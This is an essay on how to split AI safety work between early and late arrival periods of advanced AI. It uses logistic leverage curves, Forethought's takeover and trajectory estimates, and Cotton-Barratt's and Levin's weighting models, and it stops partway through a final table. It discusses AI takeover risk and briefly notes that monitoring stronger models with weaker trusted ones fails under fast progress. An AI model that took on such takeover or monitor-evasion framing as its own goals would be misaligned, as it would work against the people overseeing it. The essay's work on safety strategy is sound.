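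When work needs to start depends on how long it will take. For an arrival in 2035, a planner can count back from that year through the stages that must be done in sequence, adding time for hiring and for people to adopt the results. If the count ends in 2031, nothing is lost by waiting until then, and those who start will know more than anyone does now. If it ends in 2027, waiting for the early period to pass means starting late. The table applies this test to four kinds of work for the same arrival date, and its entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

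| Work | Who could do it later | When they would have to start | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding training methods that raise scores on existing safety benchmarks | AI researchers, with people to check them | Perhaps a year before the methods are needed | Little |
| Designing measures for failures that nobody can measure yet | People, with AI running the experiments | Before AI researchers become plentiful | AI labour that has nothing sound to aim at |
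| Training people to lead research teams | Today's team leaders | Several years before 2035 | Everyone those people would have trained in turn |
| Agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will lead | Governments | While the race is still open | The whole opportunity |

Work of the first kind can wait, but work of the last kind cannot. For the other two, a modest start now would keep the work possible without taking many people away from work on 2028. Two or three researchers could list the failures that lack a measure and try to build one for the most serious. A funder could pay a few experienced scientists to train successors, and decide in January 2029 whether to expand the programme. If the funder has set aside no money or staff time for that decision, it should not count the expansion as part of *B*.

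## How far work can change the outcome in each period

The size of a danger doesn't show how far work would reduce it, and work changes little in a period that is almost certain to go badly or well. People who want to help may still feel obliged to aim at a period with a 95% chance of catastrophe over one with a 50% chance, because it sounds more urgent.

### The logistic model

The logistic success curve quantifies how far work can change the outcome by plotting the chance of success against effort. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its name goes back at least to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about making novel systems secure.

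The model works with odds. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1 to 1, an 80% chance means 4 to 1, and a 1% chance means 1 to 99. Each unit of work multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever they were before. If *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A small increase in *x* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. This slope equals *p* − *p*², which a commenter on Ladish's post proposed as a measure of leverage. It is the same whether *p* is the probability of success or of catastrophe. The table also shows the effect of a project large enough to double the odds.

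| Chance of success | Slope | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A small unit of work does about 25 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 99%. It does equal good at 20% and 80%, but work that doubles the odds of success raises the chance more from 20%, because it moves the chance towards 50%, where each further unit of work adds the most. A large programme therefore has somewhat more reason than a single researcher to aim at a dangerous period.

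Extra work is more likely to change the outcome when the chance of success is moderate than when it is very high or very low. Suppose that success requires a fixed but unknown amount of work. An extra unit changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short. This is unlikely if the chance of success is 99%, because the total is almost certainly well above the requirement, or if it is 1%, because the total is almost certainly far below it.

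A figure near 50% doesn't always mean that extra work would help much, though. Somebody might arrive at it because half the experts they trust say 99% and the other half say 1%. If either group is right, the slope is about 0.01, so an extra unit of work does very little. In general, if the experts' estimates average *p*, the average slope is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of the estimates. A planner who gives a period a 50% chance should therefore ask whether work could change the outcome, or whether the problem is either easy or hopeless and nobody knows which.

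Leverage depends on neglectedness as well as the slope. If the logarithm of the odds rises in proportion to the logarithm of total work *T*, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) / *T*, so a planner can multiply the slope, *p*(1 − *p*), by neglectedness, 1/*T*.

### Firefighting and playing to your outs

Delaney describes two rules that lead people to aim at opposite periods. One of them, firefighting, means aiming at the periods when catastrophe is most likely. Somebody who expects AI to turn out well overall may still think an unusually early arrival would be dangerous, since it would leave little time to prepare. Half of the total risk might then lie in the earliest fifth of possible arrivals.

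Playing to your outs means aiming at the periods where success is still possible. In card games, an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so she looks for draws that would let her win and prepares for one of them. Ladish applied the term to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Someone who thinks an early arrival of advanced AI would almost certainly end in catastrophe may see outs only in later periods.

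Both rules approximate the slope, *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk. If *r* is small, the slope is nearly equal to *r*, so a planner can weight periods by their risk with little error. If *r* is close to 1, the slope is nearly equal to 1 − *r*, the chance of success.

Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 30% in the early period and 2% in the late one. Early leverage is then 11 times late leverage by the slope, and 15 times by firefighting. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 70%, late leverage is 21 times early leverage by the slope, and 30 times by playing to outs. The optimist would favour the wrong period if they played to outs, as would the pessimist if they used firefighting.

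So it matters a great deal where the world is on the curve. Ladish was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that doubling humanity's chances of survival would only take them from 0% to 0%. Yudkowsky suggested judging plans by how much they raise the log odds of survival (the *x* of the logistic model), which counts every doubling of the odds equally, however small the chance. This may help people stay motivated in a nearly hopeless position, which Ladish took to be one of its purposes, but it is a bad way to choose between periods. Doubling the odds adds about one percentage point to a 1% chance of survival and 17 to a 50% chance.

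*Success without dignity* argues that people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on that risk hardly grows. It also argues that extra effort is most valuable when many different outcomes are possible.

Commenters on Ladish's post also objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive advanced AI. They warned that people who think they have found the only out may take a reckless gamble and ruin outs they hadn't noticed. And if one of the outs is that the situation is less bad than it looks, they argued, people usually do better by making generally sensible moves. Ladish replied that he knew of no outs, but was working on things that an out might require. A planner who sees no way to succeed in 2028 could likewise have overlooked one, so it is safer to give that period a low weight than to drop it.

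### One example, three sets of weights

In an invented example, the early period has a 30% probability and an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the late period has a 70% probability and a 20% risk.

| Basis for the weights | Early period | Late period | Early period's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × risk (conditioning on catastrophe) | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 63% |
| Probability × chance of success (conditioning on success) | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 10% |
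| Probability × slope | 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.048 | 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.112 | 30% |

Firefighting gives the early period most of the weight, while playing to outs gives it very little. If leverage is measured by the slope, it is equal in the two periods, because the chance of a good outcome is as far below 50% in the early period as it is above 50% in the late one. Each period's weight is then its probability. For a project that doubles the odds of a good outcome, the early period's share of the weight rises to 39%, because the project raises the chance of a good outcome by 13.3 percentage points in the early period and 8.9 in the late one.

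The median arrival falls in the late period, both across all futures and among those that succeed, but the median catastrophe falls in the early period. A planner who targeted either of the medians in Ladish's question would therefore overlook the period that contains most of the danger.

Neither conditional probability measures how far work can change a period's outcome. Conditioning on success favours periods that need little help, as someone objected in a reply to Ladish, and conditioning on catastrophe favours periods that nobody can save.

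Suppose the risk in the late period falls from 20% to 1%. That period now needs almost no help, yet conditioning on success raises its weight from 90% to 92%. Weighting by the slope lowers its weight from 70% to 13%. If instead the risk in the early period rises from 80% to 99%, work in that period can hardly change the outcome, yet conditioning on catastrophe raises its weight from 63% to 68%. Weighting by the slope lowers its weight from 30% to 3%.

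Ladish makes a similar point in a footnote to *When you plan according to your AI timelines*. He writes that a limited AI would probably gain more time than human agreements would, but that his own efforts would matter less if this happened. A path can therefore account for much of the success even when one person can contribute little to it.

Imagining success is still useful for finding plans. If people in most successful futures have gained time, planners should look for ways to gain it. They also have to check the direction of causation, because AI could arrive late in many successful futures simply because late arrival is safer. The argument for weighting by influence applies only to work meant to change the outcome, so someone deciding how much to save for retirement should use the unweighted probability of each future.

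### What surviving a period is worth

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if a better future follows, whereas the discussion so far has counted every success as equally good. This difference in value is another reason why the most dangerous period may not be the best target.

In a model that Ord helped develop, every century is equally good and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, people can expect to complete four centuries on average, and removing all of the present century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 50%, removing it raises the average from one century to two. The gain is one century in both cases because, although more risk is removed in the more dangerous world, people who survive there can expect a shorter future. *Summary*, a post about the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports the general result that removing this century's risk is worth at most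 about as much as the century itself.

The assumption of constant risk doesn't suit AI well, since getting through one transition might end most of the danger. But planners still have to ask what kind of future they would be saving. In the Forethought paper of January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill address this by separating *takeover impact* from *trajectory impact*. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk that AI takes over, and trajectory impact comes from making the future better if AI does not take over, for example by preventing a coup.

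A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition, gives the formula. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is a future under AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If work raises *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₀ to *K*₁, then

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

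The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 60% and *K* is 0.2. Raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, while raising *K* by 0.01 adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006.

### Estimates of the future's value for 2027, 2035 and 2045

To compare periods for takeover work, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *K* for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that people will probably miss these futures if any of four things happens in the next century or so. First, fewer than 20 people might gain control of almost all the world's resources. Second, a war or an engineered pandemic might wreck civilisation. Third, too few people might start with values that would lead somewhere good after reflection. Fourth, people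 might reflect badly, for instance by fixing their values too early, or might fail to strike bargains between different value systems.

Each row of the table gives the chance of avoiding one of these failures, assuming people have avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above. Multiplying the chances in a column gives *K*.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
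|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

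The published figure of 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 scenario is wrong, because her four factors multiply to 0.157. The correction narrows 2035's lead over 2045 but does not change the order of the three dates.

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of *K* for 2027 differ by a factor of about five, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. This doesn't affect the choice between periods for takeover work, which depends only on how much the future is worth in one scenario relative to the other. The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on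 MacAskill's.

For 2035 compared with 2045, the paper gives ratios of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill, but Taylor's ratio is about 1.75 with the corrected product. In the earlier example with two equally steep periods, making the late future 1.29 to 1.54 times as valuable would lower the early period's share from 30% to between 22% and 25%, which is modest compared with the effect of choosing the wrong rule.

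The paper names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of short timelines, but the row for it contributes a factor of only 1.05 to Taylor's ratio between 2035 and 2027, and 1.08 to MacAskill's. Most of the difference comes from the rows for values and reflection, which together contribute about 1.25 for Taylor and 1.47 for MacAskill. Some of this also reflects concentrated power, because control by a hundred people would not count as extreme concentration in the first row but would still make it unlikely that somebody with good values has influence. The result still depends mainly on the rows that are hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is least confident about his number for reflection.

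A planner who doesn't share their view of the future may need hardly any of this adjustment. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values, which is a demanding standard. A planner who would be content with any future free of catastrophe and extreme concentration of power can leave out the last two rows. On either author's figures, the 2035 future is then worth only 4–6% more than the 2027 one and 8–10% more than the 2045 one, so the choice between periods would depend almost entirely on how far work can reduce the risk in each.

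Taylor and MacAskill don't claim that their numbers are very reliable. They had expected the value of the future to be highest on long timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. After the exercise they thought this was far from obvious, and said that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have given 2027 the highest value. For example, if Taylor had put the chance of avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining in 2027 at 65% instead of 50%, her estimates of the future's value for 2027 and 2035 would have been almost equal. Taylor and MacAskill think the main lesson is conceptual: a planner should multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of what follows.

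### Slower takeoff and Chinese leadership

One of the two premises behind much of the estimate is that takeoff, the rise from automated AI research to far more capable systems, will be slower if it starts later. Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production, and people will probably automate the faster of these processes first. Second, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. A slow takeoff would give governments more warning and more time to use AI advice, and would make a sudden coup harder.

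That seems plausible if AI arrives late because progress is gradual, but less so if progress stalls because one important idea is missing. Companies might keep building data centres for other uses in the meantime. Whoever found the missing idea in 2040 could then run it immediately on far more computing power than exists today, so takeoff might be faster than in 2027. Forethought's own scenario for 2035 includes a possible AI winter after current methods reach their limits.

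Taylor estimates that, if the United States dominates, the risk of a coup there is 22% on short timelines, 10% on medium ones and 7% on long ones. Her estimate falls partly because she expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines. As a rough test, if the risk stayed at 22% in 2035, her ratio between 2035 and 2027 would fall from about 1.3 to about 1.2. Slower takeoff may also affect her other guesses, but she doesn't separate out its effect.

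The other premise is that China is more likely to lead if AI arrives later, and that a Chinese lead would make the future worse. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) on short timelines, 30% on medium ones and 50% on long ones. She thinks a decisive Chinese lead would have about a 50% chance of ending in extreme concentration of power. Her total risk for 2035 is about 20% (0.30 × 50% from China plus 0.55 × 10% from the United States), which leaves the 80% in the table. MacAskill also puts the chance that a decisive lead ends this way at about 50% for China, and at 10–20% for the United States.

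It is reasonable to expect that power would be more concentrated if a one-party state led the development of superintelligence. But the estimate for 2045 also assumes that both countries will be governed much as they are now, which is a strong assumption about politics nearly twenty years ahead. The danger also comes from the United States, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the risk of extreme concentration in Taylor's 2027 scenario because it is much more likely to lead. MacAskill, crediting Taylor, mentions one possible advantage of Chinese leadership. If AI produced dangerously persuasive ideas, a state that controls information might be better able to stop them from taking over people's minds. Both writers still thought that an open society would probably reflect better.

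The premise matters more for MacAskill's conclusion than for Taylor's. If Chinese leadership carried the same risk of extreme concentration as American leadership, Taylor's ratio between 2035 and 2045 would fall only from 1.75 to about 1.6, because her low figure for reflection in 2045 accounts for more of the gap. MacAskill's gap comes mainly from starting values, which he expects Chinese leadership to harm. With that factor kept at its 2035 level, his ratio would fall from about 1.6 to about 1.1.

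No direct rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared. One reader of the forum edition, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, agreed with its direction and suggested that social biases may lead the community to neglect medium and long timelines. Multiplier comes closer to a rival estimate. Compared with 2029–2036, it puts leverage three times as high before 2029 and a third as high after 2036, but describes these multipliers as possibly "totally wrong". They reflect how neglected and how tractable each period is, but leave out the value of the future that follows. Dividing the threefold early advantage by the break-even ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 leaves an advantage of about 2.3 or 1.9. A planner who trusted both sources would therefore still find takeover work more valuable in the early period, leaving aside how likely that period is, although the dates in the two sources don't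 match exactly.

### Work on futures that avoid takeover

Conditioning on success makes more sense for trajectory work. Preventing a coup or improving public debate has no value on Taylor and MacAskill's scale if AI later takes over, so the gain in *K* must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If the risks in the invented example are risks of takeover, and trajectory work would add the same amount to *K* in either period, the early period's weight is 0.30 × 0.20 and the late period's is 0.70 × 0.80. Scaled to sum to 100%, these are about 10% and 90%, the same weights that conditioning on success gives.

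Forethought therefore prefers long timelines for this kind of work, since it thinks takeover is less likely on them. By then, more people will have worked on the problem and science will have advanced further. Slower progress would also help because a leading approach to safety, using weaker, trusted AI models to monitor and help train stronger ones, works badly if the stronger models improve too quickly.

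The best counterargument is that today's kind of AI may be unusually safe. Developers train current models on human writing first, so the models have already learned a great deal about human values when safety training begins. A later system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to teach those values. If today's methods lead directly to superintelligence, an early arrival could be less dangerous than a late one through different methods. Forethought thinks this reduces the difference but probably doesn't reverse it.

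The paper is less definite about how far work could raise *K* in each period. With another decade or two, researchers may understand the dangers better and find more effective ways to improve the future. But they will probably have less influence over the people building AI. Many researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and can get people there to consider even unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems are sentient. They would find it harder to reach the people running a government project, especially one in China.

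In the invented example, the chance of avoiding takeover is four times as high in the late period as in the early one. Setting aside how likely each period is, trajectory work would do more good in the early period if it could add less than a quarter as much to *K* in the late one. A researcher whose usefulness depends on knowing today's company leaders might lose more than three quarters of their influence by 2045. Someone working out how people with different values could share power would probably lose much less.

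## Combining the criteria in one calculation

The criteria often conflict. A planner may think the late period is more likely but still expect work aimed at the early period to be better informed and less crowded. Two published calculations combine such judgements into a single answer. One dates from 2015, when few people expected advanced AI soon, and the other from June 2026.

### Cotton-Barratt's direct model

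In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for the case where people first have to deal with roughly human-level general AI soon (within 20 years, so by 2035) with safety work for the case where this happens later (in 20 to 70 years). He left out longer waits because present work would probably matter less in those cases.

His direct model multiplies three ratios:

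value of early work / value of late work = (*p*ₑ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₑ)

The subscripts stand for early and late. *p* is the probability of the period, *n* is how relevant a unit of work done now will turn out to be, and *r* is all the relevant work, past and future, that will have been done for the period by the time a solution is needed. The late period is in the numerator of the last ratio because returns are logarithmic.

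Cotton-Barratt assumes logarithmic returns because, if nobody knows whether a problem will take 10, 100 or 1,000 units of work, each tenfold increase in the total is about as likely as any other to solve it. The longer version of the model, in his appendix, allows this uncertainty to be wider for one problem than for the other. A tenfold increase in work adds a third to the chance of success if the difficulty could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, and a sixth if it could lie anywhere across six. He left this out of the simple version because even that difference changes the answer only by a factor of two.

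He then asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, to estimate the ratios. The last row of the table is from his other model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Foresight, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

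The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. On these figures, a unit of work aimed at the early period is worth about three times as much as one aimed at the late period, even though the late period is between four and five times as likely.

### When work attracts more work

The direct model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was its most questionable assumption, so he built a growth model that goes to the other extreme.

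Suppose a field has done 100 units of work on a problem. One more unit makes the total 1% larger, and in the growth model it stays 1% larger for good, because the extra work attracts further work in proportion. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the solution is due in 2030 or 2080. The length of the period therefore drops out, and the value of a unit depends only on the period's probability and on how much work people have already done for it. If *h* is past work, then

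value of early work / value of late work = (*p*ₑ / *p*ₗ) × (*h*ₗ / *h*ₑ)

With the median estimates, the value of early-period work relative to late-period work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-period work is worth about 1.5 times as much.

The growth model favours the late period partly because it assumes that the amount of work rises exponentially for up to 70 years without levelling off, which is unlikely in any field. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The geometric mean of 3.3 and 0.66 is about 1.5, a slight advantage for the early period.

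He weakly recommended doing somewhat more early-period work as a result. He was more confident that neither period is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. If ordinary early-period work is worth 3.3 times as much as ordinary late-period work, a late-period project four times as good as usual is better than an ordinary early-period one. He also concluded that late-period work does most of its good by bringing in more people, and that those who do it should plan accordingly.

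### How much the estimates can bear

Only eight people gave a probability ratio, after discussing it, and each of the other ratios rests on only five estimates, made without discussion. The four lowest probability ratios all lie between 0.17 and 0.22, which might reflect real agreement or the effect of the discussion. All the estimates also came from one institute, whose staff presumably read and talked about much the same things.

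Multiplying everybody's lowest estimates gives 0.12 in the direct model, and multiplying the highest gives 153. In the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no one person held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might turn a definite preference for early work into a definite preference for late work.

If we vary one ratio at a time and keep the others at their medians, the direct model favours the late period only if the probability ratio is below 0.07, the foresight ratio is below 0.45, or the late period will receive less than three times as much work as the early one. None of the five researchers gave estimates of probability or foresight that low, but one thought the late period would receive only 1.4 times as much work. So total work is the only input on which they disagreed enough to reverse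 the direct model's result by itself.

The growth model's result is easier to reverse. The model favours the early period if the late period has already received more than 4.5 times as much work, and two of the five thought it had. It also favours the early period if the probability ratio is above a third, and at least one of the eight thought it was.

### The same models with an early period as likely as the late one

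A probability ratio of 0.22 gives the 20 years to 2035 about 18% of the probability and the next 50 years the other 82%. This was an ordinary view in 2015. In the first post on her new Substack, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls how bold it used to be to claim that advanced AI would arrive early. She mentions a 2016 article that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036.

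Opinion has since shifted towards much earlier dates. Under Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, slightly less than half the probability falls before 2035 and some falls after 2085, so the ratio of the early period's probability to the late period's is near 1. Replacing 0.22 with 1 and changing nothing else gives 15 in the direct model and 3 in the growth model, so both now favour the early period.

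These results are only illustrative, because the other medians are also eleven years old. The estimate that the late period would receive ten times as much work was based on comparing two decades of effort with up to seven, and most of those two decades have now passed. In 2015 the researchers also thought that the late period had received three times as much past work as the early one. That may no longer be true, because much of the field has spent several years preparing for an arrival before 2030. If the early period has now received twice as much past work as the late one, the growth model gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and favours the late period again.

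Cotton-Barratt also approached the question without a model, by asking which mistake people would make if left uncorrected. People prefer to work on dangers that are near and concrete, which might draw them to the early period. But they also hate to look silly, and if AI has only a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who prepares for that chance will probably spend twenty years on work that later looks wasted. He thought the fear of looking silly was the stronger influence, so people would neglect the early period. This argument is much weaker if the chance of AI coming soon is about 50%, and few people in AI safety in 2026 would be embarrassed to have prepared for 2030.

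### Weighting periods by their decisions

Trevor Levin, who works on grants for American AI policy at Coefficient Giving, proposed another calculation in the organisation's newsletter, Multiplier, in June 2026. He starts from decisions instead of the arrival of a particular kind of AI. A period's decision importance is its share of the total importance of all decisions that shape how AI affects the future.

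Levin thinks people have probably made some of these decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after somebody builds an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and secure civilisation, and those decisions may be among the most important. Decision importance therefore tends to fall later than the milestones in ordinary forecasts. Levin reports that Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance by March 2031, but the decision-importance shares Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation with Levin don't add up to 50% until about the end of 2034.

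Levin then multiplies each share by a leverage factor and rescales the products to add up to 100%. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage factor | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

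The leverage factors reverse the order of the periods. The years after 2036 go from the largest share of decision importance to the smallest DIAL share, while the years before 2029 go from the smallest to the largest.

The factors are the weakest part of the calculation, because Levin adapted them from Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey on a slightly different question. He thinks the arguments for larger differences between periods are about as good as those for smaller ones. The importance shares and his reasons for giving early years more leverage both come from Greenblatt, so much of the calculation depends on Greenblatt's judgement.

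The two columns that Levin multiplies are also tied to different dates. Decision importance is assigned to the date of a decision, whereas much of the case for higher leverage concerns futures in which AI arrives early. A law passed in 2028 may matter most in a future where transformative AI arrives in 2036. If a third of the decision importance before 2029 comes from such later-arrival futures and should have a leverage factor of 1, the early share falls from 44% to about 38%. This correction is modest, but a planner who thinks most decisions before 2029 are of this kind should make a larger one.

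### A two-year degree, worked through

Multiplier applies these criteria to somebody deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. From 2029 through 2036, the degree would make them 40% more effective each year than if they had gone straight into an entry-level job. After that, the advantage would disappear because employers would care more about the rest of their career.

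If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal. Starting work in 2027 gives seven years at normal effectiveness. Doing the degree first and starting in 2029 gives five years at 1.4 times normal effectiveness, which is also worth seven. Levin reports that the degree is slightly better if he replaces this date with a probability distribution, and more clearly better if he weights the years by decision importance, but worse once he adds the leverage factors.

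A simplified version shows where the result turns. Count a year's work in proportion to the decision importance of that year, spread each period's importance evenly over its years, and assume that the student does nothing useful while studying. If *m* is the leverage factor before 2029, going straight to work is worth

15*m* + 25 + 20

and taking the degree is worth

1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

Years after 2036 are the same with or without the degree, so they cancel out. The degree adds 18 points to the later periods and subtracts 15*m* from the early one, so it lowers the total once *m* exceeds 18/15 = 1.2.

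| Leverage factor before 2029 | Value of starting work | Value of the degree | Difference the degree makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | +5% |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | −16% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | −30% |
| 6 | 135 | 63 | −53% |

At Levin's factor of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth taking.

The threshold of 1.2 depends on assumptions that a real applicant could refine. The threshold rises to 1.6 if the student can do a quarter of a normal job while studying. It rises to 1.5 if a fifth of the early decision importance falls before January 2027, when the course hasn't started. It rises to nearly 1.6 if the degree keeps helping after 2036, even with the leverage factor of a third for those years. All three changes together raise it to about 2.6, which is still below 3.

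Work experience, by contrast, favours skipping the degree. The example assumes that people who go straight to work are no better at their jobs in 2029 than in 2027. If two years of work make them 15% more effective, the degree's advantage shrinks to 25 percentage points and the threshold falls to 0.75. Going straight to work is then the better choice even if early years have no special leverage.

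Levin is on a four-year leave from his own master's and says he will probably not go back, but he doesn't conclude that everyone should skip one. A master's can easily be the better choice for somebody who needs a degree to get any policy job, since the 40% would then be far too low.

### Counting the same fact twice

People who combine criteria are apt to use one fact under several names.

Later labour is the easiest to count twice. Suppose the two periods are equally likely, the early one will receive 10 units of work, and the late one will receive 50, of which people will do 40 after the early period has passed. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit aimed at the early period is worth five times as much as one aimed at the late period, entirely because of those 40 units. Without them, both periods would receive 10 units and an extra unit would be worth the same in either. A planner who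 then doubled the ratio to ten because work for the late period can wait would be counting the later work twice. The rule for dividing present work between the periods also depends on those 40 units, so it can replace the ratio but shouldn't multiply it.

If later labour will be better than present labour, that is a reason to defer work on late periods, but it doesn't make work on early periods more valuable.

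Foresight is harder to count only once. Levin gives early years more leverage partly because people probably know which companies, countries and techniques will matter, so they can target their work more precisely. His factor of 3 therefore already includes some foresight. A planner who multiplies it by Cotton-Barratt's foresight ratio of 1.5 gets 4.5 and counts some of the same advantage twice.

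A calculation can also leave foresight out of the count of other people's work, even though Cotton-Barratt defines total work as *relevant* work. Someone who discounts their own late-period work for poor foresight, but counts everyone else's in full, makes the late period look both harder to help and more crowded than it is.

Neglect causes a similar confusion. If nobody has prepared for the early period, it may look dangerous, neglected, and full of easy opportunities. The lack of preparation can properly affect both the level of risk and the total amount of work. But dividing by a small total already accounts for the easy opportunities, so adding them separately would count them twice.

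One remedy is to measure tractability by what a *proportional* increase in work would achieve. A planner can ask whether 1% more work would reduce the risk more in 2028 or in 2035, and then separately ask how much work 1% is in each year. Somebody with a particular project in mind may find it simpler to estimate directly what the project would change in each period. That also avoids the overlap, but other people can check only the final guess.

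Both published calculations also leave out how good the future would be after a success. Forethought estimates that this value is 1.29 to 1.54 times as high for 2035 as for 2027. A planner can include it without double counting, as long as the other factors measure only the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Averages of ratios

When inputs are uncertain, averaging the ratio of early to late value can mislead. Suppose a planner thinks there is an even chance that a unit of work does ten units of good in the early period and one in the late, and an even chance of the reverse. The ratio of early to late value is then either 10 or 0.1, which averages 5.05 and makes early work seem about five times as valuable. But the ratio of late to early value also averages 5.05, so the same method favours late work by the same factor.

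The right method is to average the value of each period's work before dividing. Both averages are 5.5, so the ratio is 1 and the planner has no reason to prefer either period. Cotton-Barratt warns about this in a footnote.

The same care applies to total work, because a unit's value depends on 1/*r*. EdoArad (2023), in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, explains that the average of 1/*x* is larger than 1 divided by the average of *x*, unless *x* is certain. In an example from a comment on the post, *x* is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so 1 divided by the average is 0.67, while the average of 1/*x* is 0.75.

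Using the average total for a period understates the value of work in it, and the error grows with uncertainty, which is large for later work. Suppose the early period will certainly receive 10 units of work, while the late period is equally likely to receive 100, if interest in AI safety keeps growing, or 10, if it collapses. The average late total is 55, which seems to make early work 5.5 times as valuable. But a unit of late work is worth 1/100 in one case and 1/10 in the other, an average of 0.055, while a unit of early work is worth 1/10. Early work is therefore only about 1.8 times as valuable. Most of the expected value of late work comes from the case where interest collapses.

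This kind of error can be much larger. In an example from *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, averaging the ratio of cost to effect gives $3,400 for each life saved, 34 times too much. EdoArad's readers disagreed about which average is right when both cost and effect are uncertain, but they agreed that the problem disappears when the amount spent is fixed. A planner can therefore fix the input, say one year of one person's work, and average what it would achieve.

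### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table compares how much each input could change the answer, using figures from earlier sections and from Cotton-Barratt's report. A number above 1 favours the early period. The risk figures come from the invented optimist and pessimist, and the rest are estimates or rough calculations that use slightly different periods, so the ranges mainly show relative size.

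| Input, early to late | Low | High | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 1.9 | Ord's 10% within about three years; the top of Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% before 2028 |
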